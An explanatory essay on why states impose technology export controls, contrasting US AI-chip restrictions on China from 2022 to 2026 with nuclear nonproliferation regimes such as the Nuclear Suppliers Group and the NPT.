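# Why states control emerging technologies: keeping a lead over rivals and stopping the spread of weapons

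## What technology controls are and what they are for

Technology controls are rules by which a state limits who abroad may obtain advanced goods, software, know-how or services. Their main legal form is the export control, which bars an item from leaving the country, or going to certain users, without a licence. According to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025), the United States has mostly used export controls to keep strategic competitors from acquiring technology with military uses and to curb the spread of weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological arms). It has also used them to punish foreign states or firms and to keep surveillance tools from repressive governments. The first two purposes bear most directly on war between states. They share statutes, forms and licensing officers, and people often discuss them as one.

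In November 2025 the White House told other federal agencies that it would not let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its B30A chip to China. The news site The Information first reported this, and Reuters relayed the report in *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). The B30A was a scaled-down version of Nvidia's best product, but large clusters of it could still train the language models behind chatbots. The refusal was a White House decision rather than a published ruling on one application.

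On June 23, 2003, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear equipment, denied an Iranian firm computer-controlled lathes and machining centres. Iran Watch's *Sazinah Ghorveh Manufacturing Company* (2008) lists the firm under Iran's nuclear weapon programme. Such machine tools make car parts, but they can also make parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

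Officials used the same legal power in both cases but gave different reasons for using it. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives, told a hearing in January 2026 that if Nvidia's chips went freely to China, its ruling party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported. China already had AI, and withholding chips was meant to keep it from pulling ahead. On Iran, Prisk (2010), then a British business minister, told Parliament that the UK refused any licence that carried an unacceptable risk of helping Iran's nuclear programme, but respected Iran's right to a peaceful civilian programme as long as Iran met its international obligations. The concern was that a state without nuclear weapons might get them.

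The chip ban is a frontier control, meant to keep a rival major power behind at the leading edge of a technology. Withholding the lathes is a nonproliferation control, which aims to stop a weapon, or the means of making it, from reaching states or groups that lack it.

### How an export control works

A licensing system starts with a control list, which sets out the items that need permission. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two. One covers items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Members call it the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement that the buyer accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other covers items that also have non-nuclear uses. According to the group's own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls*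 (2026), it tries to limit this second list to items that are both "significant" and "controllable". The lists have no legal force until members write them into national law, and each member, rather than the group, decides on its own licence applications.

Industrial goods come in grades, so an entry usually sets a technical threshold. The group's dual-use list controls aluminium tubes only if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals and the tube is more than 75 millimetres across. This covers material fit for a centrifuge rotor but not an ordinary window frame. The thresholds for AI chips are based on computing performance, and manufacturers design with them in mind. Nvidia has repeatedly built weaker chips for the Chinese market, and before the B30A decision the Trump administration had hinted it might allow a version 30 to 50 percent weaker, according to The Decoder's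 *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

Lists also have to cover components, because a buyer can buy the parts of a machine separately. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's centrifuge programme sought components for 50 centrifuges from European companies and gave drawings of individual parts to four suppliers, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*.

An exporter whose product meets the threshold applies for a licence. In the United States the application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and the departments of Defense, State and Energy also review it. They can approve it, deny it, or return it without action. Each decision follows a licensing policy, which can range from case-by-case review to near-automatic refusal. Until November 2010, British officials weighed each application to export a certain list of dual-use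 goods to Iran. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Notice to Exporters* (2010) then told firms that officials would refuse all such applications unless there was "manifestly no risk".

A licence can also carry conditions. When BIS opened the way in January 2026 for sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, it required the Chinese buyer to have procedures for screening its own customers and an independent US laboratory to test the product. Such controls can still permit many sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had sought permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Some of the approved chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US defence department designates as Chinese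 military companies. BIS had not necessarily refused the rest, since an application can be pending or returned without a decision. An approval also does not oblige anyone to trade. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China.

Licensing officers look at the buyer as well as the item. The best-known American tool for this is the Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose purchases, even of ordinary commercial products, need extra licences. BIS (2023) told Congress that the list "is not a blacklist" but a way to assess transactions, with a published review policy for each party on it.

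An end-use control goes further and covers unlisted goods if the government has reason to think they will be used in a weapons programme. British officials applied it by writing to the exporter, who then needed a licence for goods that had not required one before. The DTI, Britain's trade department at the time, counted 822 licence refusals between 2002 and 2004, of which 270 were based on this control. Governments created end-use controls for weapons of mass destruction, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to have them. Equivalent controls for conventional military uses came later and remain rarer. Britain had none it could use against China until December 2021, according to *Export Control and Emerging Technology Control in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Stewart, 2022).

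These controls depend on the buyer being who the paperwork says it is. In April 2003 French authorities, acting on German intelligence, stopped a freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta and removed 214 aluminium tubes. The shippers had declared that the tubes were for the Chinese aeronautics industry, but German prosecutors said they were for North Korea's nuclear programme. According to experts cited in DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003), centrifuges built with the tubes could have produced about ten kilograms of enriched uranium within two years.

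A recent British case went through most of these steps, but out of order. Cygnet Texkimp, which makes carbon-fibre machinery, wanted to ship equipment to Armenia, and in October 2024 the government's licensing unit judged that it needed no licence. After a report in the Guardian and an inquiry by a parliamentary committee, the unit identified one component that did. Its mistake about that component had cleared the whole shipment to leave without a licence. The company applied again, and the minister refused, citing national security and the risk of diversion, meaning that the goods might end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minster of State for Trade* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

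### Foreign-made goods, services and know-how

US law controls some foreign-made goods, because controls on exports from the United States alone would miss products that foreign firms make with American inputs. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25 percent for most destinations, 10 percent for a few, and zero for some items. The foreign direct product rule covers specified goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment, when they are going to specified places or buyers. It applies even if the goods contain no American content. Advanced chip plants everywhere rely on American tools, so the US government can restrict sales of chips made by a Taiwanese company.

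Subsidiaries and rented computers raise a similar difficulty. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is; officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A company can also use chips it doesn't own by renting time in someone else's data centre. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to address this with a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies and is due to take effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

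Know-how is harder to control than goods. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague, US law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export". Stewart lists other ways technology can leave without a shipment, including hiring foreign staff to run production lines, buying whole companies, and theft over computer networks. Stewart would license the service of designing and building a supercomputer as well as the sale of its parts, because the processors are fairly generic and much of the skill lies in connecting and cooling them. According to Stewart, many governments have barely engaged their universities on any of this.

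### Terms for technology, weapons and rivalry

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Carbon fibre, for example, goes into bicycles and missile casings. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that a buyer cannot easily replace. Stewart's example is the precision equipment for making the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, manufactures this equipment. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, argue that a large civilian market makes a control costly and hard to design, but that a scarce physical component may still make it feasible. They add that attempts to deny access to something almost entirely software-based will probably fail.

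Proliferation can mean the spread of weapons to new holders, as when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, or the growth of existing arsenals, as when the American stockpile went from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 30,000 in the mid-1960s. Nonproliferation controls deal with the spread to new holders.

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side responds to the other's efforts. After Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, Germany began building ships of the same type, and Britain ordered more. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response, a problem known as the security dilemma. For example, a government that builds a missile shield may only want to survive an attack, but its rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so it builds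 more missiles.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up their arsenals faster (arms-race stability). Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find add to crisis stability, since a surprise attack would not disarm their owner. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences helped arms-race stability by removing one reason to add missiles. New technology can disturb either kind of stability. Gallagher and colleagues point to systems that improve the odds of a disarming first strike or shorten the time leaders have to decide.

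### The bodies that coordinate controls

A government's refusal to export an item achieves little if another country supplies it. Exporting states have therefore formed informal suppliers' groups that agree on common control lists. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and commit not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the state that refused it.

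| Body | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949–1994 | Coordinate Western technology embargoes on the Soviet bloc |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Keep nuclear trade from contributing to nuclear weapons |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Keep exports from contributing to chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Limit the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction |
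| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, with no named target state |

Rival states sometimes belong to these bodies together. The Soviet Union joined the United States at the 1975 London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while CoCom was embargoing it. China belongs to the same group today and is the main target of American chip controls. So a state can be a partner in stopping the spread of weapons and also a target of controls meant to keep a lead over it, in the same years and under the same body of export law.

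The purpose can also decide whether a control is worth having, even when the weapon and the law are the same. Gallagher and colleagues asked which of five emerging technologies an American official could usefully control by denying access. They found that only hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, were both feasible and desirable to control, and only if the aim was to limit how many countries get them. Denial would come too late against China and Russia, which already have advanced programmes. Gallagher and colleagues thought negotiated limits and confidence-building measures would do more to reduce the risk of a surprise attack or an arms race with those two countries. The question is how far the purpose of a control also affects its design, justification and effects for other technologies, above all AI.

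## Controls meant to keep a lead over a rival power

A frontier control targets a peer, meaning a state that already makes some version of the technology or could within a few years. Denial can't stop such a state from having the technology at all, only keep it behind, so the measure of success is the length of the lead. If Chinese firms reach a given level of performance L years after American firms do, the American lead is L years. A control works to the extent that it makes L longer than it would otherwise have been. China can improve every year while the control works, and it can also fall behind for unrelated reasons.

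Refusing to sell may also slow the seller, who loses revenue that would have paid for research. A control therefore lengthens the lead only if it delays the rival more than it delays the seller.

Both sides keep improving, so officials have to keep revising the threshold. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was fast enough to need an American licence for export to dozens of countries, under limits that officials had written for much larger machines. Some newer rules raise the threshold on a schedule. A January 2025 rule lets factories treat some chips as outside the strictest AI controls. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a finished chip without high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) could qualify in 2027 if it had fewer than 35 billion transistors, and from 2029 if it had fewer than 40 billion.

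### A fixed gap or the largest possible lead

Whether a government should raise its export threshold over time depends on the size of the gap it wants. Suppose a new generation of chip appears every two years and the government aims to stay two generations ahead. In 2022 it allows exports of the 2018 chip, and in 2026 it allows the 2022 chip, so the buyer always trails by four years. If the government instead wants the gap to be as large as possible, it keeps the threshold fixed. In 2026 the best chip it allows is still the 2018 one, which is by then four generations old.

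For a long time American practice was closer to the fixed gap. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described a practice of keeping Chinese chip manufacturing at least two generations behind the state of the art. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale" approach in a September 2022 speech. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

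The two aims give China different incentives. Under a sliding scale, Chinese firms can expect to buy each American chip a few years late, so they have a reason not to spend heavily on a substitute, and American firms keep a market for older products. Chinese firms can't expect this if the United States seeks the largest possible lead. That policy also has no natural stopping point, because it always favors a wider gap.

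Biden officials set another kind of limit with the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning very tight rules on a few technologies with large military consequences and more or less normal trade in everything else. The doctrine limits how many technologies a government controls, but not how far behind it tries to keep the rival in each. In practice, the number of technologies controlled and the size of the lead are hard to separate. To hold a lead in AI chips, the United States went on to control the machines that make them, the memory inside them and eventually the rental of computers that contain them.

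### The American chip rules, 2022 to 2025

On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the rules a landmark in US-China relations.

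The 2022 rule covered chips that crossed two thresholds, one for processing speed and one, set at 600 gigabytes a second, for how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia cut the link speed of its restricted A100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

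In October 2023, BIS stopped using link speed and relied instead on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. A second test measured performance relative to chip area, to address attempts to get the same power from many small chips. The licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

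Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of just under 2,400 kept it below the lowest limit for a chip of its kind. But TPP measures arithmetic, and running a finished AI model also depends heavily on how quickly memory can supply data to the processor. The H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, which China could not legally buy.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and placed 140 further organisations on the Entity List. BIS said one purpose was to "impair the capability" of certain countries to make advanced chips, which went beyond denying them a product. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that store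 what an AI system has learned. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that this part applied to unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The reversals over the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls by telling Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Chinese officials then discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20.

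In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such a licence, but now they would judge each application on its merits. According to the Federal Register notice, an exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. Total sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

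The government's share rose to 25 percent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the chips enter the United States, incur a 25 percent import tariff, and then go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its share through an import tariff.

Nvidia's leading line when the rule came out was Blackwell, and the H200 belongs to the generation before it. The B30A, which the White House had refused two months earlier, was a Blackwell chip. Allowing the older generation and withholding the newer one is the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, whether or not anyone in the administration saw it that way.

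### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

BIS concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim final rule of November 16, 2026, narrows that position considerably. Unusually, BIS did not write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term an executive order now prescribes for AI.)

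The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres "wherever located" if they supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre in Norway that rents enough capacity to Alibaba is therefore within the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, correctly reported that the rule applies to data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead reported that it restricts sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

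A significant volume is anything above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200 chips at 15,800 TPP each. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 chips of about the same TPP, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that operate as a linked whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) points out that the rule also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

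The licence requirement still legally applies to the chips. Anyone who exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will serve such customers. The new requirement does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because no chips are exported. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would control remote access more directly.

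The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some reports wrongly gave the end of this period as the rule's starting date. Officials will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat.

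A separate part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion. None of the five is a rival at the frontier of AI, but the control covers them because chips could pass through them to a country that is.

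### China's draft controls of October 2026

China has begun to write its own controls. On October 16, 2026, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items would include core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Exporting design technology for AI chips with stacked components would need a licence.

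The draft restricts the transfer of technology but not most use of it. Xie and Huang reported in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026) that a company would be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a customer's servers abroad. Letting foreigners use the same model through an app or a programming interface would not count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for new open-source releases. The American rule of November, by contrast, restricts remote use above a certain volume. American officials worry about what Chinese developers could build with rented chips, whereas a foreigner who rents a Chinese model does not obtain the model itself.

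Beijing's main stated reason for the control is to prevent misuse. In ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Answers Questions on the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that AI able to write and alter malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure and military systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups. The spokesperson also said the list is not aimed at any country. On this account, the list would be a nonproliferation control.

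But some of the draft fits that description badly. It would ban exports of production technology for perovskite solar cells, an advanced type in which Chinese firms lead, and that technology seems to have little use for a terrorist group. The ministry promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, so the threshold for control would move over time. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the list would keep other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. An unnamed solar executive described the approach as opening up mature technologies and guarding new ones. Unlike the American rules, the draft does not name a rival.

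### The argument for frontier controls

The case for keeping a rival behind rests on four premises:

1. The technology yields military power.
2. The rival depends on imports for it.
3. Denial costs the rival more than it costs the state that denies.
4. A larger lead makes that state safer.

All four conditions have to hold. If AI chips had no military value, there would be no military advantage to deny China, and if China could make equally good chips, denial would only cost American firms sales.

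The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases the November 2026 rule on what China could do with the computing power of AI chips, including designing weapons, running cyber operations and producing disinformation. Critics usually object that these are a small part of what the chips do, and that the real purpose is to hold back China's economy. In a statement on additions to the Entity List, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of continuing to "overstretch the concept of national security".

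Some American conduct supports the accusation. If an H200 chip in China is a danger, paying the US Treasury 25 percent does not reduce that danger. In November 2025 BIS also suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the suspension alongside Chinese promises to license exports of rare earths and other minerals, so the rule seems to have had some value in a trade negotiation.

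Defenders can answer that governments bargain over security all the time, as in arms control. Their better reply is that the same chip can be used to run a shopping site or plan a cyberattack, and no inspector can confine it to one of them after the sale. BIS has exempted harmless uses that it thinks it can separate from the others, such as recommender systems.

This reply needs a limit, because almost anything that makes a country richer also helps its armed forces, and the same reasoning would allow the United States to embargo fertiliser. The premise is sound only where a technology contributes fairly directly to military power, which AI probably does most directly through cyber operations. The two governments more or less agree on this, since China proposes to prohibit exports of AI for generating malicious code on the ground that it could be used against defence systems. Their agreement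 makes it hard to dismiss the premise as a pretext, though it doesn't show that every American chip rule has a military purpose.

In 2022 China relied on foreign suppliers for both the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. But an export control gives the buyer a reason to end its dependence. Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia's products now had to consider that they might lose access to them, and their government had a stronger case for subsidising domestic suppliers. The research firm Rhodium Group described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China hurried to replace American technology.

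The main argument for selling China somewhat older chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to sell enough to get them "addicted" to it. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

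The dispute over selling American chips to China depends mainly on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy them. China discouraged purchases of H20 chips in 2025, which suggests that it would not slow much. If so, sales add to China's computing power now and do little to prolong its dependence. But the same evidence also complicates the case for a strict ban, because it implies that the dependence is temporary under either policy. A control that relies on this dependence works only for a limited time, and the controlling state has to use that time well.

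Designing a leading chip costs about the same however many copies the company sells, so sales in a large foreign market help pay for the next design. In the fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion of its $130 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong, more than the roughly $13 billion it spent on research. When the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. The American Action Forum, a free-market policy institute, argues that bills to tighten the controls further would probably limit AI development in the United States as well.

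When demand for AI chips exceeds what factories can produce, a chip that does not go to China goes to another customer at a similar price, so the seller loses little revenue. Nvidia's total revenue rose by more than half in the following year, although it sold few AI chips to China after April. The January 2026 rule reflects this, since its conditions about American supply and factory capacity would be pointless if chips were plentiful. The objection about research money is therefore weak during a shortage. It would be much stronger if demand fell, and it is already stronger for companies that make chipmaking equipment.

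Several of those companies are not American. The Dutch company ASML earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China, mostly from older machines that it could still sell there. When an ally joins the controls, its companies give up sales to protect a lead that belongs mainly to the United States. The ally may also suspect that American competitors will take the business its companies lose.

The United States has used both pressure, through its rules on foreign-made goods, and reward to get allies to adopt matching controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the December 2024 rules exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had done so. If every supplier stops selling the same machine, none of them loses the order to another. In a commentary on the October 2023 rules, the Center for a New American Security wrote that the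 United States had seemed aggressive a year earlier partly because it was acting alone, and judged that its partners had since become more closely aligned (CNAS 2023). However, matching controls do not bring back the lost revenue, and no arrangement compensates the allies for it.

Denying China leading-edge chips during a shortage plausibly hurts China more than it hurts the United States. The balance is much less clear for older equipment, where buyers have more alternatives and allied companies bear much of the loss.

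### Containing a rival or out-competing it

A state can also lengthen its lead by advancing faster itself, through research, investment and skilled immigration. Writers on technology rivalry distinguish this from containing a competitor, which means slowing its progress. American officials call the two approaches "promote" and "protect". The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 combined them. It offered about $39 billion to build chip factories in the United States and barred recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

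Out-competing a rival does not require the rival to depend on imports or allies to cooperate, and it continues to work after the rival has built its own supply chain. Its weakness is that new ideas leak. Chinese engineers read American papers and study American products, and repeating an advance is usually quicker than making it first, so faster American progress can speed up China's too. This is the best argument for adding some containment. The two policies conflict, though, when containment blocks sales that would have paid for research, or when visa rules meant to protect know-how turn away people who would have produced more of it.

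In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity in past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread them widely through their economies, which were often not the ones that led in inventing them. If AI is similar, a two-year lead in the best model may matter less than how many engineers and firms can use a good one. Chip controls could still have an effect, since spreading AI through an economy takes a great deal of computing power, but the gap between the best models would be a poor measure of that effect.

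Containment and out-competing both assume that a larger lead makes the leading state safer. This fourth premise concerns strategic stability, and whether it holds depends on how a rival behaves when it sees the gap widening.

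## Controls meant to stop weapons from spreading

Nonproliferation controls apply to anyone who lacks the weapon, including allies. In the mid-1970s South Korea, an American ally, arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would separate plutonium that can fuel a bomb from used reactor fuel. American officials pressed France to withdraw the offer, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea dropped the French deal. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, according to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019). American officials were worried that South Korea would get a bomb at all, not that it would overtake the United States in nuclear technology.

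A control therefore succeeds to the extent that it keeps the number of holders of a weapon below what it would otherwise have been. Nine states hold nuclear weapons today. Delay counts too, since holding up a programme for ten years means one fewer holder during that time.

Officials care about more than how many states have nuclear weapons. In 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, said the United States aimed to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' nuclear weapons programmes, as the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in a review collected in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead despite American objections, US officials sought promises that they would not test a weapon or announce that they had one. The number of nuclear-armed states had already risen, but an undeclared bomb might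 give other countries less reason to build their own.

Rival powers can work together to enforce controls meant to stop a weapon from spreading, because usually neither wants anyone else to get the weapon. They can't do that with frontier controls, because China wants to close the lead that the United States wants to lengthen.

### The nuclear treaty of 1968

The main legal instrument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and took effect in 1970. The text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which tested its first bomb just over two years before the cutoff.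 All other countries can join only as states without nuclear weapons.

People usually describe the treaty as a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material does not go into bombs. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The five also promise not to hand over weapons or help anyone else build them.

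The promise not to build weapons is firmer than the promise to disarm. It took effect at once, and inspectors check compliance. The disarmament promise only commits states to negotiate, with no deadline, and the treaty's inspection duty does not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without weapons could no longer bargain over its renewal.

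A member may also build enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection, and so come close to having a bomb without breaking the rules. In a review in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), the political scientist Jane Vaynman calls this a gap built into the treaty and traces it partly to an American misjudgement. British officials worried in the 1960s that the gas centrifuge might let a country enrich uranium "in a garage or cellar". American officials overestimated how difficult the technology was and how far ahead they were in it. They also needed to offer states without weapons a concession, and the drawbacks of further restrictions seemed too great.

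### Supply rules after India's test

The treaty also restricts exports. A member may supply nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under inspection. In the early 1970s a group of exporting states called the Zangger Committee began working out which items this rule covered. But India had not signed the treaty and had insisted on separate arrangements with each supplier instead of international inspection.

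India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 deal. The reactor's heavy water and some of the technology for separating the plutonium came from the United States. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not allow that distinction, since its ban covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, but it did not bind India.

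American and Soviet officials responded by bringing the main exporters together in 1975, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines of January 1976 asked members to limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and to insist on inspection of any they did sell. Members could still sell reactors, because a country that has only reactors cannot extract material for a bomb. The informal group could also bind France, a major exporter that did not join the treaty until 1992. Gheorghe reports that France and West Germany resisted joining the group but gave way under pressure from Washington and Moscow.

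At first, a buyer could accept inspections of an imported plant while running an uninspected one of its own. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group began to require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and added the list of dual-use goods. But it has made exceptions, such as letting members sell civilian nuclear technology to India in 2008, even though India still had not joined the treaty.

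States control other weapons through different combinations of treaties and suppliers' groups. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban the weapons for every member, including those that already had them. The chemical treaty has its own inspectors, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile under it in 2023. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme after signing it. Exporters formed the Australia Group, which supports both treaties, after Iraq used imported chemicals to make the gas it used against Iran. No treaty bans the possession of missiles, but members of the Missile Technology Control Regime operate on a presumption that they will refuse to export any missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They keep their own missiles and promise nothing in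 return, which makes the regime the most one-sided of these arrangements.

### Why the superpowers policed the treaty together

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long had two competing explanations. In the "grand bargain" account, states without nuclear weapons willingly agreed to forgo them in exchange for technology and the promise of disarmament. In the "cartel" account, the United States and the Soviet Union imposed an unequal rule on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) presents a game-theoretic model in which neither explanation holds without the other.

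An agreement to go without nuclear weapons would collapse if nobody enforced it. Most states would rather few countries had the bomb than all of them, so they will go without it if others do. But a few want it whatever the others do. Once one of these gets it, its neighbours have less reason to abstain, and some will change their minds. Abstaining is therefore sensible only if someone can be relied on to stop the few states that want the bomb regardless.

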